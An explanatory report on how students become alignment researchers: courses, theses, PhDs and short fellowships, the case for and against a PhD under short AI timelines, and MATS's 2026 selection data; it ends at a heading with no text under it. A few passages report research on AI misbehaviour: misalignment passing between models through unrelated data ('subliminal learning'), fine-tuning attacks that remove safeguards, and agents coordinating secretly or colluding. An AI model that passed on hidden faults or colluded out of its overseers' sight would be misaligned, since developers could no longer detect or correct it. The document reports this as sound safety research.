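# University courses, theses and fellowships as a source of alignment researchers

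## How students become alignment researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Alignment researchers work at frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), nonprofits, universities and a few government bodies. They enter the field through university courses, bachelor's and master's theses, PhDs, and short fellowships in which an experienced researcher guides a project. Most of the fellowships run outside universities. Training programmes tend to advertise under the broader term "AI safety", which also covers misuse and security, so many figures about training cover more than alignment.

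### What the work consists of

Technical work on alignment ranges from experiments on existing models (empirical research) to mathematics about how future systems might behave (theoretical research). Mikhail, who posted a guide to training programmes on the forum LessWrong, estimates that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work.

One example of fellowship research is a project on "subliminal learning" by fellows at Anthropic. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment passed between models in the same way. Strict filtering of the data did not stop the effect, which appeared only when both models had the same base model. A developer who trains a new model on an older one's output could therefore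 copy a fault without seeing anything wrong in the data.

The daily work involves a lot of programming. Stephen Casper, then in the second year of a PhD at MIT, told Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on research topics, that he was "someone who codes every day". MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches newcomers to divide an empirical project into exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation. Roughly, a researcher examines a model until something looks odd, designs experiments that could prove the obvious explanation wrong, and then condenses the findings into a form other people can check.

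AI tools have changed this routine. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 for *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Some teams at frontier labs said that their processes had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards AI agents that write whole features on their own. Senior engineers got more out of the agents than junior engineers did because they could tell when the code was bad and explain why.

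Theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they usually start by looking for a property that a safe system ought to have, then try to design algorithms with that property or a way to check whether a system has it. One well-known open problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. There are fewer jobs in theoretical research, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

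Both kinds of work have research leads and research contributors. A lead generates and selects research ideas and directs others in testing them, while a contributor mainly carries out research that someone else has planned. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, who take the term "research lead" from the researcher Rohin Shah, estimate in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that it takes about five years to become one. Leads need enough technical skill to run a project, but their judgement about which projects are worth running sets them apart. Contributors to empirical work need to be very good programmers, and many are software engineers by trade. Google DeepMind's safety team, quoted by 80,000 Hours, once said that a rough test for its engineering posts was whether the applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

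Frontier labs also employ engineers who build safety techniques into products. For example, these engineers must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS's interviewees, nobody can learn this work outside a frontier lab, and the labs mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. Students finishing a fellowship or a PhD usually compete for research jobs instead.

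The lead/contributor split is a little crude. In 31 earlier interviews for MATS, from 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted people into three types: Connectors, who link theory to experiment and start new lines of research; Iterators, who run many experiments quickly and learn from each; and Amplifiers, who know enough research to be useful but do most good as managers and communicators. A seasoned Iterator may well lead a team, so the types do not correspond exactly to leads and contributors.

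### Four routes in

**Taught courses.** A university course usually lasts a term, with a lecturer in charge and funding from tuition fees or the state. Students earn credits and may complete a project. ETH Zurich's 2025 course on the reliability of AI systems, a neighbouring subject, is typical, with lectures, a project and an exam. Courses on alignment itself are newer (Harvard has one), and students have often organised their own. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections, with experienced teaching assistants and no work between meetings. It covers the basics of neural networks, then moves on to deception, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and regulation.

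A bachelor's or master's thesis is the first research most students do, and it comes with a supervisor. It can be short. *My thesis experience on saving the oceans using AI* (2021), a student's account from Cranfield University, describes a three-month project that made up 40% of a British master's degree. *KTH master thesis*, a guide for students at a technical university in Stockholm, distinguishes the supervisor, who gives regular feedback, from the examiner, who checks the result for novelty, soundness and clarity. It recommends choosing a topic close to somebody's current research and describes PhD students as good supervisors.

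Alignment topics sometimes appear on ordinary departmental lists of thesis projects. The University of Duisburg-Essen has offered bachelor's and master's theses on finding the neurons in a language model that matter for safety, and on how well models resist fine-tuning attacks, which try to remove a model's safeguards by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Students whose department has no lecturer in the area have to look elsewhere for advice. *AI Safety Project Support*, by the student group Durham AI Safety, directs thesis writers to lists of open problems and free outside mentoring. A student who completes an alignment thesis leaves with a degree, a written piece of research and possibly a professor willing to write a reference.

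**PhDs.** 80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years. It can be shorter in Germany. The Brendel Group, a machine-learning group in Tübingen, says three to four years, but with rare exceptions it only takes students who already have a master's degree. A professor supervises the student, though older students and postdocs may do much of the daily teaching. Students normally receive a salary or stipend. *4 PhD Positions in AI Safety*, a notice for posts at the University of Stuttgart, offers contracts on the German public-sector pay scale.

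Foundations also fund some PhD places. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition and, in the US, the UK and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. Unusually, fellows agree that if they join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing, they will give half of their pay from it to charity. Besides the doctorate and some papers, a PhD student gains several years' practice at setting a research agenda and carrying it out.

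Mentored programmes usually last about three months. Part-time ones such as SPAR are online and unpaid, and people do them alongside a degree or a job. Full-time ones pay a stipend and provide an office. MATS, which is full-time, runs for 12 weeks in its winter 2027 round. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. It provides about $15,000 a month for compute (the processors and processor time that AI experiments need) and, in the rounds that began in May and July 2026, a stipend of $3,850 a week. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and the fellows choose among them and shape the details.

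Philanthropists or AI labs fund the fellowships. Funding from a lab doesn't always come with access to its internal systems. OpenAI (2026), for example, gives its fellows a stipend, mentors and credits for using its models, but no such access. In return, it expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows also leave with a mentor who has watched them work, which helps considerably when they look for a job.

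### One student's path

A hypothetical computer science student joins a reading group like MAIA's in her second year. After eight weeks she can follow the field's arguments but has not done any research. The following year she uses her project in a machine-learning course to test whether a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) still refuses dangerous requests after fine-tuning. The project is modest, but she learns from it whether she likes doing research.

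From here she could follow the sequence Mikhail lays out. She might first take a short course from BlueDot, a training organisation, which lasts five or six days and is easy to get into. Next is ARENA, a month of programming exercises on how language models work inside. She can attend in person or study the material on her own. Many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know it. She then applies to a part-time programme, where she joins a small team under a senior researcher and aims for a first strong result, preferably a publication. Mikhail warns that she will probably need several such programmes in a row to get one.

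A student who has had a paper accepted at a workshop, one of the smaller and less selective meetings attached to a big conference, can apply for a full-time fellowship or a PhD. The fellowship may be the harder of the two to get, even though it is much shorter. 80,000 Hours suggests that a top-20 machine-learning PhD requires something like one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as third author. Mikhail has the impression, which he admits is anecdotal, that the median person on a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper in the main programme of a top conference, or an equivalent achievement. Anthropic, though, does not require a PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. Mikhail could still be right, because formal requirements are a poor guide to who wins a place when many strong people apply.

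If she takes the fellowship and it goes well, she may get a job as a research contributor soon afterwards. MATS's interviewees explained that their organisations have few senior people with time to supervise, so a bad hire wastes scarce supervision time, and they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate over any credential or publication. They also complained that three months is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some fellows do not find a job and go on to another fellowship. Roman, in a 2026 overview of the field's training, calls this "fellowship hopping" and notes that most of those who do it keep applying for jobs. If she takes the PhD instead, she will enter the job market years later but have a better chance of being hired as a lead.

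Many people skip stages or take them in another order. Mikhail advises anyone who already has several machine-learning publications to apply straight to the most selective fellowships or to jobs. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* is by someone who did a doctorate in combinatorics, a branch of pure mathematics, then spent about two years writing software for startups, took a fellowship and became a research lead at Timaeus, a research organisation. Imperial College London's *Francis Rhys Ward* profiles a mathematics graduate who came across some articles on alignment while travelling around Europe. He then worked on interpretable machine learning at the University of York before taking a master's degree in AI.

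### Why so much of the training grew up outside universities

AI Safety Camp, where applicants work together on research projects, held its first round in 2018. The Future of Life Institute began funding PhD students and postdocs in 2021. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people in the world were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. Because there were so few researchers, and many of them worked at companies and nonprofits, most universities would have had nobody to teach the subject or supervise a thesis on it. 80,000 Hours told its readers that there were probably no university courses yet and they would have to study by themselves.

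Students and nonprofits filled the gap with reading groups and fellowships. *AI safety university groups*, an article urging students to start reading groups, reported that a group using a ready-made curriculum could attract dozens of participants on one campus. Fellowships offered a few hours of an experienced researcher's attention, which reading groups could not, and they could recruit mentors from companies and nonprofits as well as universities. They have grown quickly, and MATS alone now has 631 alumni, including governance fellows, which is about twice the 2022 estimate for the whole technical field.

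The AI labs started their own fellowships later. Anthropic's programme has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI announced a pilot in April 2026. That autumn, MATS moved to three rounds a year, while the Future of Life Institute took no new applications as it reconsidered its fellowships. Universities have also been hiring. In May 2026, ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, advertised three or four PhD places in one Tübingen group that studies the safety of AI agents.

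Students who want to enter the field get three kinds of advice. Gleave and colleagues argue that a PhD is usually the best training for anyone who hopes to lead research, because it gives them years of practice at choosing questions under an experienced supervisor. Supporters of short mentored programmes say a capable person can start useful work much sooner, after a few months with the right mentor. Others favour the courses students take and the theses they write anyway, which could reach far more people and require much less of them. The disagreement is about five questions: how far a shortage of compute restricts research at universities, how the pressure to publish affects students' work, which questions a student can answer in a few months, where graduates end up and how much of that their training caused, and whether the field is short of trainees or of people to supervise and employ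 them.

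## The case for a PhD, and whether there is time for one

Adam Gleave did a PhD and enjoyed it, which surprised many of the people he knew in AI safety. In an article written with two colleagues, he recommends a PhD as the default for anyone who hopes to become a research lead. They think too many such people go into independent research or engineering jobs instead. Their claim is narrower than the article's title might suggest, because they do not think most people in the field need the degree.

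### How a PhD could make a research lead

The case for a PhD starts from Gleave's view that research leads are scarce and that this is one of the main things holding AI safety back. He gives no figures, but if he is right, each new lead also speeds up other people's work, and a long training could be worth the time.

A PhD has to be long because people learn to judge ideas by trying them out, and testing a single idea can easily take six months. An experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of whether an idea is promising, so a student who brings a mentor one idea a week gets roughly 250 judgements over five years, compared with ten finished experiments. The student should also ask for the reasoning behind each judgement, and try to predict what other professors, postdocs and senior students would say about the same idea. Eventually the student will disagree with the supervisor about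 some ideas, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

Someone who learned only from a mentor's forecasts, and not from experimental results, could pick up the mentor's blind spots along with the good judgement. Asking several researchers helps, and so does finishing some projects, which is one reason to train for years rather than months.

A good PhD programme offers an experienced mentor and several years for research. Professors in top departments have at least ten years of research experience, and Gleave considers them comparable to senior team leads at the best industry labs. They also have a reason to help their students, because universities judge them partly by how well those students do. Students get three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough time to try two or more risky agendas, and under a hands-off supervisor they can work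 on almost anything. Gleave admits that many students waste that time on safe, incremental work.

He suggests that a PhD student spend the first year or two working on other people's ideas with someone who has time to give detailed feedback, such as a junior professor or a postdoc. These projects don't have to be about safety. Meanwhile, the student keeps a list of ideas and writes up the best as one- or two-page proposals. Safety researchers can say whether a proposal would matter if it worked, and other AI researchers can say whether it is likely to work. Later, the student runs projects alone and tries to combine them into a research agenda.

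### Why other routes might teach this less well

Independent researchers have as much freedom as PhD students and no pressure to publish, but they usually lack a mentor. Without one, they have to develop each idea until the results show whether it was any good, so they learn slowly. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Lacking a mentor matters less in interpretability, where experiments give quick answers. Isolation is also bad for motivation. Gleave points out that even entrepreneurs, who are unusually driven, are advised to find a co-founder.

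Research contributors have colleagues and a manager, but little chance to practise on their own ideas. Industry labs often set their agendas from the top. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often have a fixed agenda too, and Gleave worries that their staff may be too junior to mentor well. He still recommends working as a contributor for a year or two before a PhD, since companies tend to teach engineering faster and better than universities. He also warns that a PhD stipend, which feels generous straight after an undergraduate degree, feels like a massive pay cut after an industry salary, so anyone planning to go back should keep to a strict budget.

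Some commenters on the article thought he was too hard on industry. One had joined OpenAI without a degree, after publishing papers with little mentorship, and had since spent a lot of time exploring their own research directions, but called their case unusual and cautioned against generalising from it. Another guessed that five years as a research engineer would build research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who began a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit, says that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

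So a PhD is clearly not necessary, but it is harder to tell from a handful of successes whether one improves a person's chances. Gleave observes that most research leads at the industry labs seem to have PhDs, but this isn't much better evidence. According to the commenters, Google DeepMind used to require the degree for research scientists, and a lab that hires that way will end up with leads who have PhDs whether or not the training helped.

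Gleave would steer quite a few people away from a PhD:

- Those who want to be excellent contributors to empirical research should join a great team as engineers.
- Those heading for communications, project management or operations would get little use from the degree.
- Those who expect transformative AI within about five years would finish too late.
- Those who think today's safety methods are more or less sufficient should help to implement and scale them, because new agendas would then add little.

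The choice also depends on the specific offers. He thinks a machine-learning engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

### What the degree may fail to teach

Gleave says a PhD trains students to predict whether a project will work, but he concedes to his critics that it does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. He makes an exception for departments where other people care about alignment. Students in other departments have to learn this elsewhere, for example at safety conferences, in shared offices in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, or through an internship with a safety team.

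This is a bigger concession than it looks, because whether an idea will work is only half of what a research lead has to judge. A student in a group with no interest in alignment could finish the degree well trained in that half but having had to teach themselves the other. One commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was more pessimistic, estimating that developing and evaluating research programmes took up less than 1% of the time.

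The German ex-student makes a similar complaint. People inside a company hear about safety problems as they arise and know what evidence would convince the decision-makers. Academics, in this account, often "stare at a wall, invent a problem, convince themselves it's important" and work on it for years. Their first thought about a new project may be whether it would make a popular paper. The essay makes an exception for fundamental research, since nobody expects a company to adopt it straight away.

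A commenter on Gleave's article objected more harshly that many PhDs teach students bad methods and a style of writing meant to sound clever and obscure the point, and that some give students a reason to commit fraud. The commenter argued that unless the supervisor produces clear and honest research, "almost any other job will be better preparation for a research career".

Gleave agreed that such groups exist and that students should do everything they can to avoid them, by reading a supervisor's papers closely and asking the current students hard questions. But he disagreed with the conclusion, arguing that a PhD drills certain habits into people even when the supervisor is nothing special. They learn to compare a new method with a baseline, which is a simple or existing method, because a good score means little alone. They learn to repeat a training run with several random seeds, the numbers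 that set its chance elements, in case the first result was luck. They also learn to report confidence intervals, which show how much uncertainty remains. Gleave often found these habits missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

If close mentoring is enough to instil the habits, Gleave's examples support good supervision in general rather than the PhD in particular. He also offered as evidence that most people he had seen study under flawed supervisors turned out to be fine researchers, but admitted that he couldn't be sure about this. Universities select their students carefully, so these people might have done well anyway.

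*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* disputes the central step in Gleave's argument, that a PhD provides frequent feedback. A student may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who has many other students and isn't an expert in the topic, and projects run for months or years before anyone knows whether they succeeded. The essay argues that companies and nonprofits usually provide more check-ins and a team to learn from. But it also says that having a great mentor matters more than any of this, and Gleave would agree. His own argument assumes one meeting a week, so the disagreement is about how many supervisors use that hour well, and neither side has data on that.

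Both sides say that PhDs can damage students' mental health. Gleave replies that much of the strain comes from trying to create something new with little feedback, which any future research lead has to go through. He has the impression that independent researchers, and staff at some alignment nonprofits, may be no better off. More structured jobs are often easier on people. He suggests that anyone at high risk choose a supervisor very carefully and seriously consider alternatives to a PhD.

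### Supervisors who leave for industry

A student who accepts all of Gleave's advice still needs to find a good supervisor who will stay in academia. Another commenter on his article complained that academics willing to supervise safety PhDs were "evaporating into industry positions", and worried about how many students universities could train this decade.

In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk on research careers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein lists reasons to leave academia for industry, including more leverage over the future, better access to cutting-edge problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. He made this move himself. He did a PhD at Berkeley and a postdoc at Stanford, became known for early work on diffusion models (now widely used to generate images), and works at Anthropic.

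Nobody in these discussions counted the departures, so it is hard to say how large the loss is. One commenter would bet, unhappily, that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Another doubted that labs were a natural place to turn beginners into researchers. Gleave's partial answer is that PhD students also learn from labmates, postdocs, taught classes and peer review. That helps a student in a large group with several people working on safety, but does little for one whose supervisor was the only person in the department who cared about the subject. Before accepting a place, a student could reasonably ask who else could supervise them if their supervisor left.

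### Whether there is time

Gleave's case for a PhD assumes about five years of training. He says the degree looks unattractive to people who expect transformative AI sooner than that, but much better to people who expect it in ten years, because they would still have about five years to work as leads. One reader objected that "in ten years" and "within ten years" are different forecasts. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years thinks it could arrive next year, and so has more reason to start useful research at once.

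Sohl-Dickstein has pressed the time objection on academics harder than most. He made it in a talk in August 2025, repeated the talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, and gave an updated version at Stanford in June. It drew wide attention online in October. The talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task people can do, in about three years. A little later the same student was planning to finish a PhD in two years, do a postdoc and look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student believed the forecast in casual conversation but not when making life plans.

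His advice follows from treating the short forecast as true:

1. A project should take less time than AI needs to overtake it. The outcome to avoid is two years of hard work that a newer model could have done in three days.
2. Researchers should therefore prefer ambitious, targeted projects in fairly large collaborations. This discourages slow, open-ended exploration, which he called "horrifying" but probably true.
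3. Safe careers are no longer safe. If AI is going to disrupt every path, someone who picks a less exciting job for its security gives up the excitement and gets little security in return.

By June 2026 he had more evidence for the first point. According to the abridged transcript in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), the length of the software tasks that models could complete alone had grown about tenfold in less than a year, faster than he had predicted. He had nearly stopped writing code and rarely read any.

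None of this is quite advice to avoid a PhD. DeepTech's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026), an account of the June talk, notes that he never directly said whether a PhD is still worth doing if AGI arrives within three years. The warning about two-year projects does not rule out a PhD, which can consist of several short projects. His third point could even favour a PhD for a student who wants to do one more than anything else. He also recommends safety research, partly because the field is small for its importance and partly because it often still lacks the right questions. In his slides, he advises those who stay in universities to do something that is only possible there.

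The second point conflicts with Gleave, who thinks people develop judgement through the kind of exploration that Sohl-Dickstein expects to become impractical. When someone in the June audience asked about this, Sohl-Dickstein answered, according to DeepTech, that free exploration was valuable but that researchers might use AI tools to get more out of it. He also described Claude, Anthropic's model, as a graduate student who carries out work extremely well but has poor research taste. This gives young researchers a reason to develop taste now, although he did not claim that people would keep the advantage for long.

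Phillip Isola, who runs a research group at MIT, addresses the same worries in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) and favours starting a PhD. The piece, published in late September, gives ten short answers to questions his students keep raising. One question is how anybody can start a five-year PhD when the world is about to change so much. Isola replies that a PhD student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, so when the frontier moves, the student can move too. He answers the complaint that an AI will do this year's work better next year by saying that getting to next year may require this year's work.

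Isola disagrees with Sohl-Dickstein fairly directly about learning. He expects that becoming an expert in a subject will take nearly as many hours in future as it used to, because the human brain limits how fast people learn and new tools will help only somewhat. He thinks people will still need that expertise, perhaps especially if AI becomes smarter than they are, because they will want humans in the loop who deeply understand each piece.

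Sohl-Dickstein assumes that human researchers may have only two to five years left to contribute intellectually, whereas Isola assumes that people will keep a role in research for a long time and that future experts will need about as much training as today's. If AI came to do all research better than people and nobody needed people to check it, most of Isola's reasons for doing a PhD would no longer apply, though his last one, doing it "for the love of the game", still would.

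Isola's point about expertise is especially relevant to alignment, where society may want people who can examine an AI system without relying on what the system reports about itself. But it rests on the assumption that a well-trained person can understand a system smarter than any human, and alignment researchers don't yet know whether that is true.

Forecasts have not settled whether there is time for a PhD. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November discussion in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. A student who applies this winter would start in autumn 2027 and, if the degree takes four to six years, finish between 2031 and 2033. On Kokotajlo's odds, AI would probably surpass every human expert before the student was halfway through. Erdil's median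 date for full automation is 2040, which would leave seven to nine years of work after graduation. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, is closer to Isola's view. It treats AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, changes that.

Students could instead ask how much better a PhD would have to make them to justify the wait. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, worked through an example in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), using figures from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its users gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, then six years away. Suppose that research after AGI is worthless and that a PhD delays a career by six years. The delayed career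 then keeps 41/91, or about 45%, of its value, so the PhD is worthwhile if it makes the later work a bit more than twice as good. The forecasts are out of date, but the same calculation works with new ones.

Lawsen thought the calculation was unfair to the PhD because doctoral students do research. He compared the degree to an entry-level research job and mentioned Collin Burns, who had released a notable paper by the second year of a PhD.

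This makes a large difference. Suppose, as one of Gleave's commenters did, that a PhD triples the quality of a person's research. Let T be the number of years for which human research stays useful, and let w be the value of a year of PhD research compared with a year in the job the student gave up. A five-year PhD then comes out ahead when

3(T − 5) + 5w > T.

If the PhD research is worthless (w = 0), the PhD is the better choice only if T is more than seven and a half years. If the research is worth half as much as the job, the threshold falls to six and a quarter years. If it is worth just as much, the PhD is better whenever T is more than five years and no worse when T is shorter. The tripling is only a guess, but the calculation shows why a PhD on alignment from the first year is much less risky than an unrelated one done for the training.

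A commenter on Lawsen's article objected that the calculation treats all years before AGI as equally valuable. The field was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so early work could shape what many later people did. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten. Lawsen accepted the point but said other effects make later years more valuable. Researchers will understand the dangerous systems better just before they arrive, and a growing number of juniors makes each lead more valuable. He also argued that a PhD removes the junior years of a career, which are the least productive, rather than pushing every year back.

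His main conclusion, that personal fit matters more than timelines, seems right for people whose forecasts run to decades, but it is hard to accept for someone who shares Kokotajlo's shorter timelines. The arguments better support another commenter's suggestion that shorter timelines should raise the bar for doing a PhD, so that fewer people do one and those who do are especially well suited to it.

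Students can also leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for people finishing fellowships without firm plans, stresses this point. An application takes between a few days and a few weeks, fees are around $80 each, and an offer gives the applicant most of a year to decide. A student who later finds something better can quit, though the supervisor may be upset and hesitate to take the next applicant interested in safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who had planned from the start to reconsider partway through, and was glad of it. Quitting doesn't help if AGI arrives with little warning, but being able to quit means a student doesn't have to commit five years on the basis of one forecast.

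### Places and money

A few schemes pay specifically for doctoral work on AI safety. The best known has been the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowship. Besides five years of tuition and a stipend, it gives fellows $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing, and it refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. Existing PhD students could apply if they had no other funding for this work, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, which gives a deadline of 21 November 2025. The institute is reconsidering its fellowships, so new applicants can't count on this one.

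The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work together and with people, has a newer fellowship. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 fellows chosen from 240 applications, a success rate of about 6%. Applications rose 35% from the first round in 2025. Some of the work is alignment research. One fellow will study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate secretly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents to catch collusion.

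In Britain, public money pays for centres for doctoral training, which admit students in yearly groups. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes itself as the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. The first group started in September 2024, and the university plans for about 12 students a year and 60 over five years. Advertised pay has risen from £20,780 a year for a law place, in the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), to £31,000, tax-free, in the SAINTS CDT's more recent *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. The higher figure is for students who qualify for home fees, under a pilot scheme called TechExpert.

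Applicants send the University of York an expression of interest, which staff read without names attached. Those shortlisted then come to York for a group discussion and an interview. Entry for 2026–27 has closed, and the competition for 2027–28 has not yet opened. The centre covers alignment, but its main subject is how to keep increasingly autonomous systems safe throughout their working lives, in settings such as transport and healthcare. It recruits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists as well as computer scientists.

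A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* listed other British centres with related subjects, including safe and trusted AI at King's College London and trustworthy language technology at Edinburgh. The commenter put their acceptance rate at about 10%.

York and the Cooperative AI Foundation together take about 26 people a year, so most students who want an alignment PhD will have to apply for ordinary machine-learning places and find an interested supervisor. One adviser said Berkeley had more people thinking about existential risk from AI than any other university, and also recommended Boston and Toronto. The adviser thought students should choose a supervisor before a university. For foreigners, an American PhD is also one of the easier ways to get long-term permission to work in the US.

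An ordinary PhD place may even do more for the field than one dedicated to safety, a point *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes in the degree's favour. A safety organisation that turns one applicant down will hire someone else who cares about safety. A machine-learning department might well give the place to someone who doesn't, so a student who takes it and works on alignment adds a researcher the field would not otherwise have had. The argument is much weaker for York or the Cooperative AI Foundation, where the next person on the list probably wants to work on safety too.

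## The case for short mentored research programmes

Someone who already programs well, or has done research in physics, may not need another five years of training to be useful in alignment. Supporters of short mentored programmes think such a person mostly lacks a good question, a mentor who can tell when an idea is bad, colleagues who care about the same problems, and enough money to work full-time. A programme can provide all of this within months, without requiring participants to get a university place first.

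Ryan Kidd, a MATS executive director, thinks the alternative for many of these people is fairly bleak. They would apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety researchers, and hope that a mentor answered their emails. In MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Thomas Larsen estimates that he learned more than three times as fast in the programme as he would have alone. He had been planning to study an abstract mathematical theory because he liked the maths, and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. Johannes Treutlein credits MATS with matching him to the researcher Evan Hubinger, whose projects would otherwise have been harder to join. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, and fellows can watch each other work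 before committing to anything.

MATS picked these people for its home page, so their stories show how a programme can help but not how often it does. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Thirty-two respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Still, MATS seems to help people partly by teaching them and partly by showing employers ability they already had.

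### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The summer 2026 round was MATS's biggest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research or theory. Later they apply to streams within those tracks, each of which is a research agenda with one or more mentors. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors.

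MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May, describes the selection in much more detail. The analyses almost certainly come from MATS staff or someone working for them, because they use individual applications, mentors' ratings of fellows and records from five rounds, and they recommend changes for the next round. Their figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors match the programme's public page, but that page doesn't say how many people applied, so the number of applicants comes from the analyses alone.

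Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving the job to each stream. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts the people left at each step:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked their tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of 2,203.
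2. A language model then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. Mostly on the strength of these scores, 804 people reached the last stage.
3. These people applied to individual streams. Streams tested, interviewed or otherwise engaged with 519 of them and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The analyses elsewhere say that about 600 people reached the last stage. This probably refers to the empirical track, where the count was 638.

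Applicants may not use language models themselves unless a particular test allows it, and MATS can disqualify those who do.

For the empirical track, the score S combines research skills (R), technical execution (T) and soft skills (C). Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (M), software engineering (E) and mathematics (A):

S = 0.50 × r × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × C

T = 0.50 × M + 0.30 × E + 0.20 × A

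The multiplier r is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience is directly relevant to the streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The total runs from 0 to 4, which implies the same range for each part.

Take a hypothetical physicist with good research experience in an adjacent area (R = 3, r = 0.85). She is a strong mathematician (A = 4) and a good programmer (E = 3) but has done little machine learning (M = 1), and she gets 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.2, and her total is 1.275 + 0.77 + 0.45, or about 2.50. Raising her machine-learning engineering score from 1 to 3 would add 0.35. Classing her research as distant instead of adjacent would subtract 0.375, so the reviewer's classification matters about as much as a large improvement in her machine-learning engineering.

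MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* used data on 480 applicants who had reached the last stage to calculate which weights would best predict whom the streams ranked. Research skills rose to 57% of the total and mathematics from 7% to 23%, while machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. With these weights the physicist would score about 2.98. Machine-learning experience may still be useful, because the first two stages had already removed many of the people without it. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the old ones.

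The score was fairly good at finding applicants mentors would want. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical track's 1,683 applicants into fifths by score. Streams ranked 29% of the top fifth, 8% of the next and at most 3% of each of the others. Much of that gap arises because low scorers rarely got as far as a mentor. Among applicants who reached the last stage, one ranked by some stream had a higher score than one ranked by none about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

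Finding people who will do good research is hard. In three earlier rounds, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports almost no relation between the summer score and results on a work test designed by Anthropic, among the 87 applicants with both.

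These comparisons slightly understate how well the selection process works, since they leave out the weakest applicants, whom any sensible process would reject. But they suggest that MATS is much better at spotting applicants who are unlikely to succeed than at ranking the strong ones. MATS draws the same conclusion and advises against trying to optimise the process much further. Many applicants who just missed a place would presumably have done about as well as those who got one.

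### Twelve weeks with a mentor

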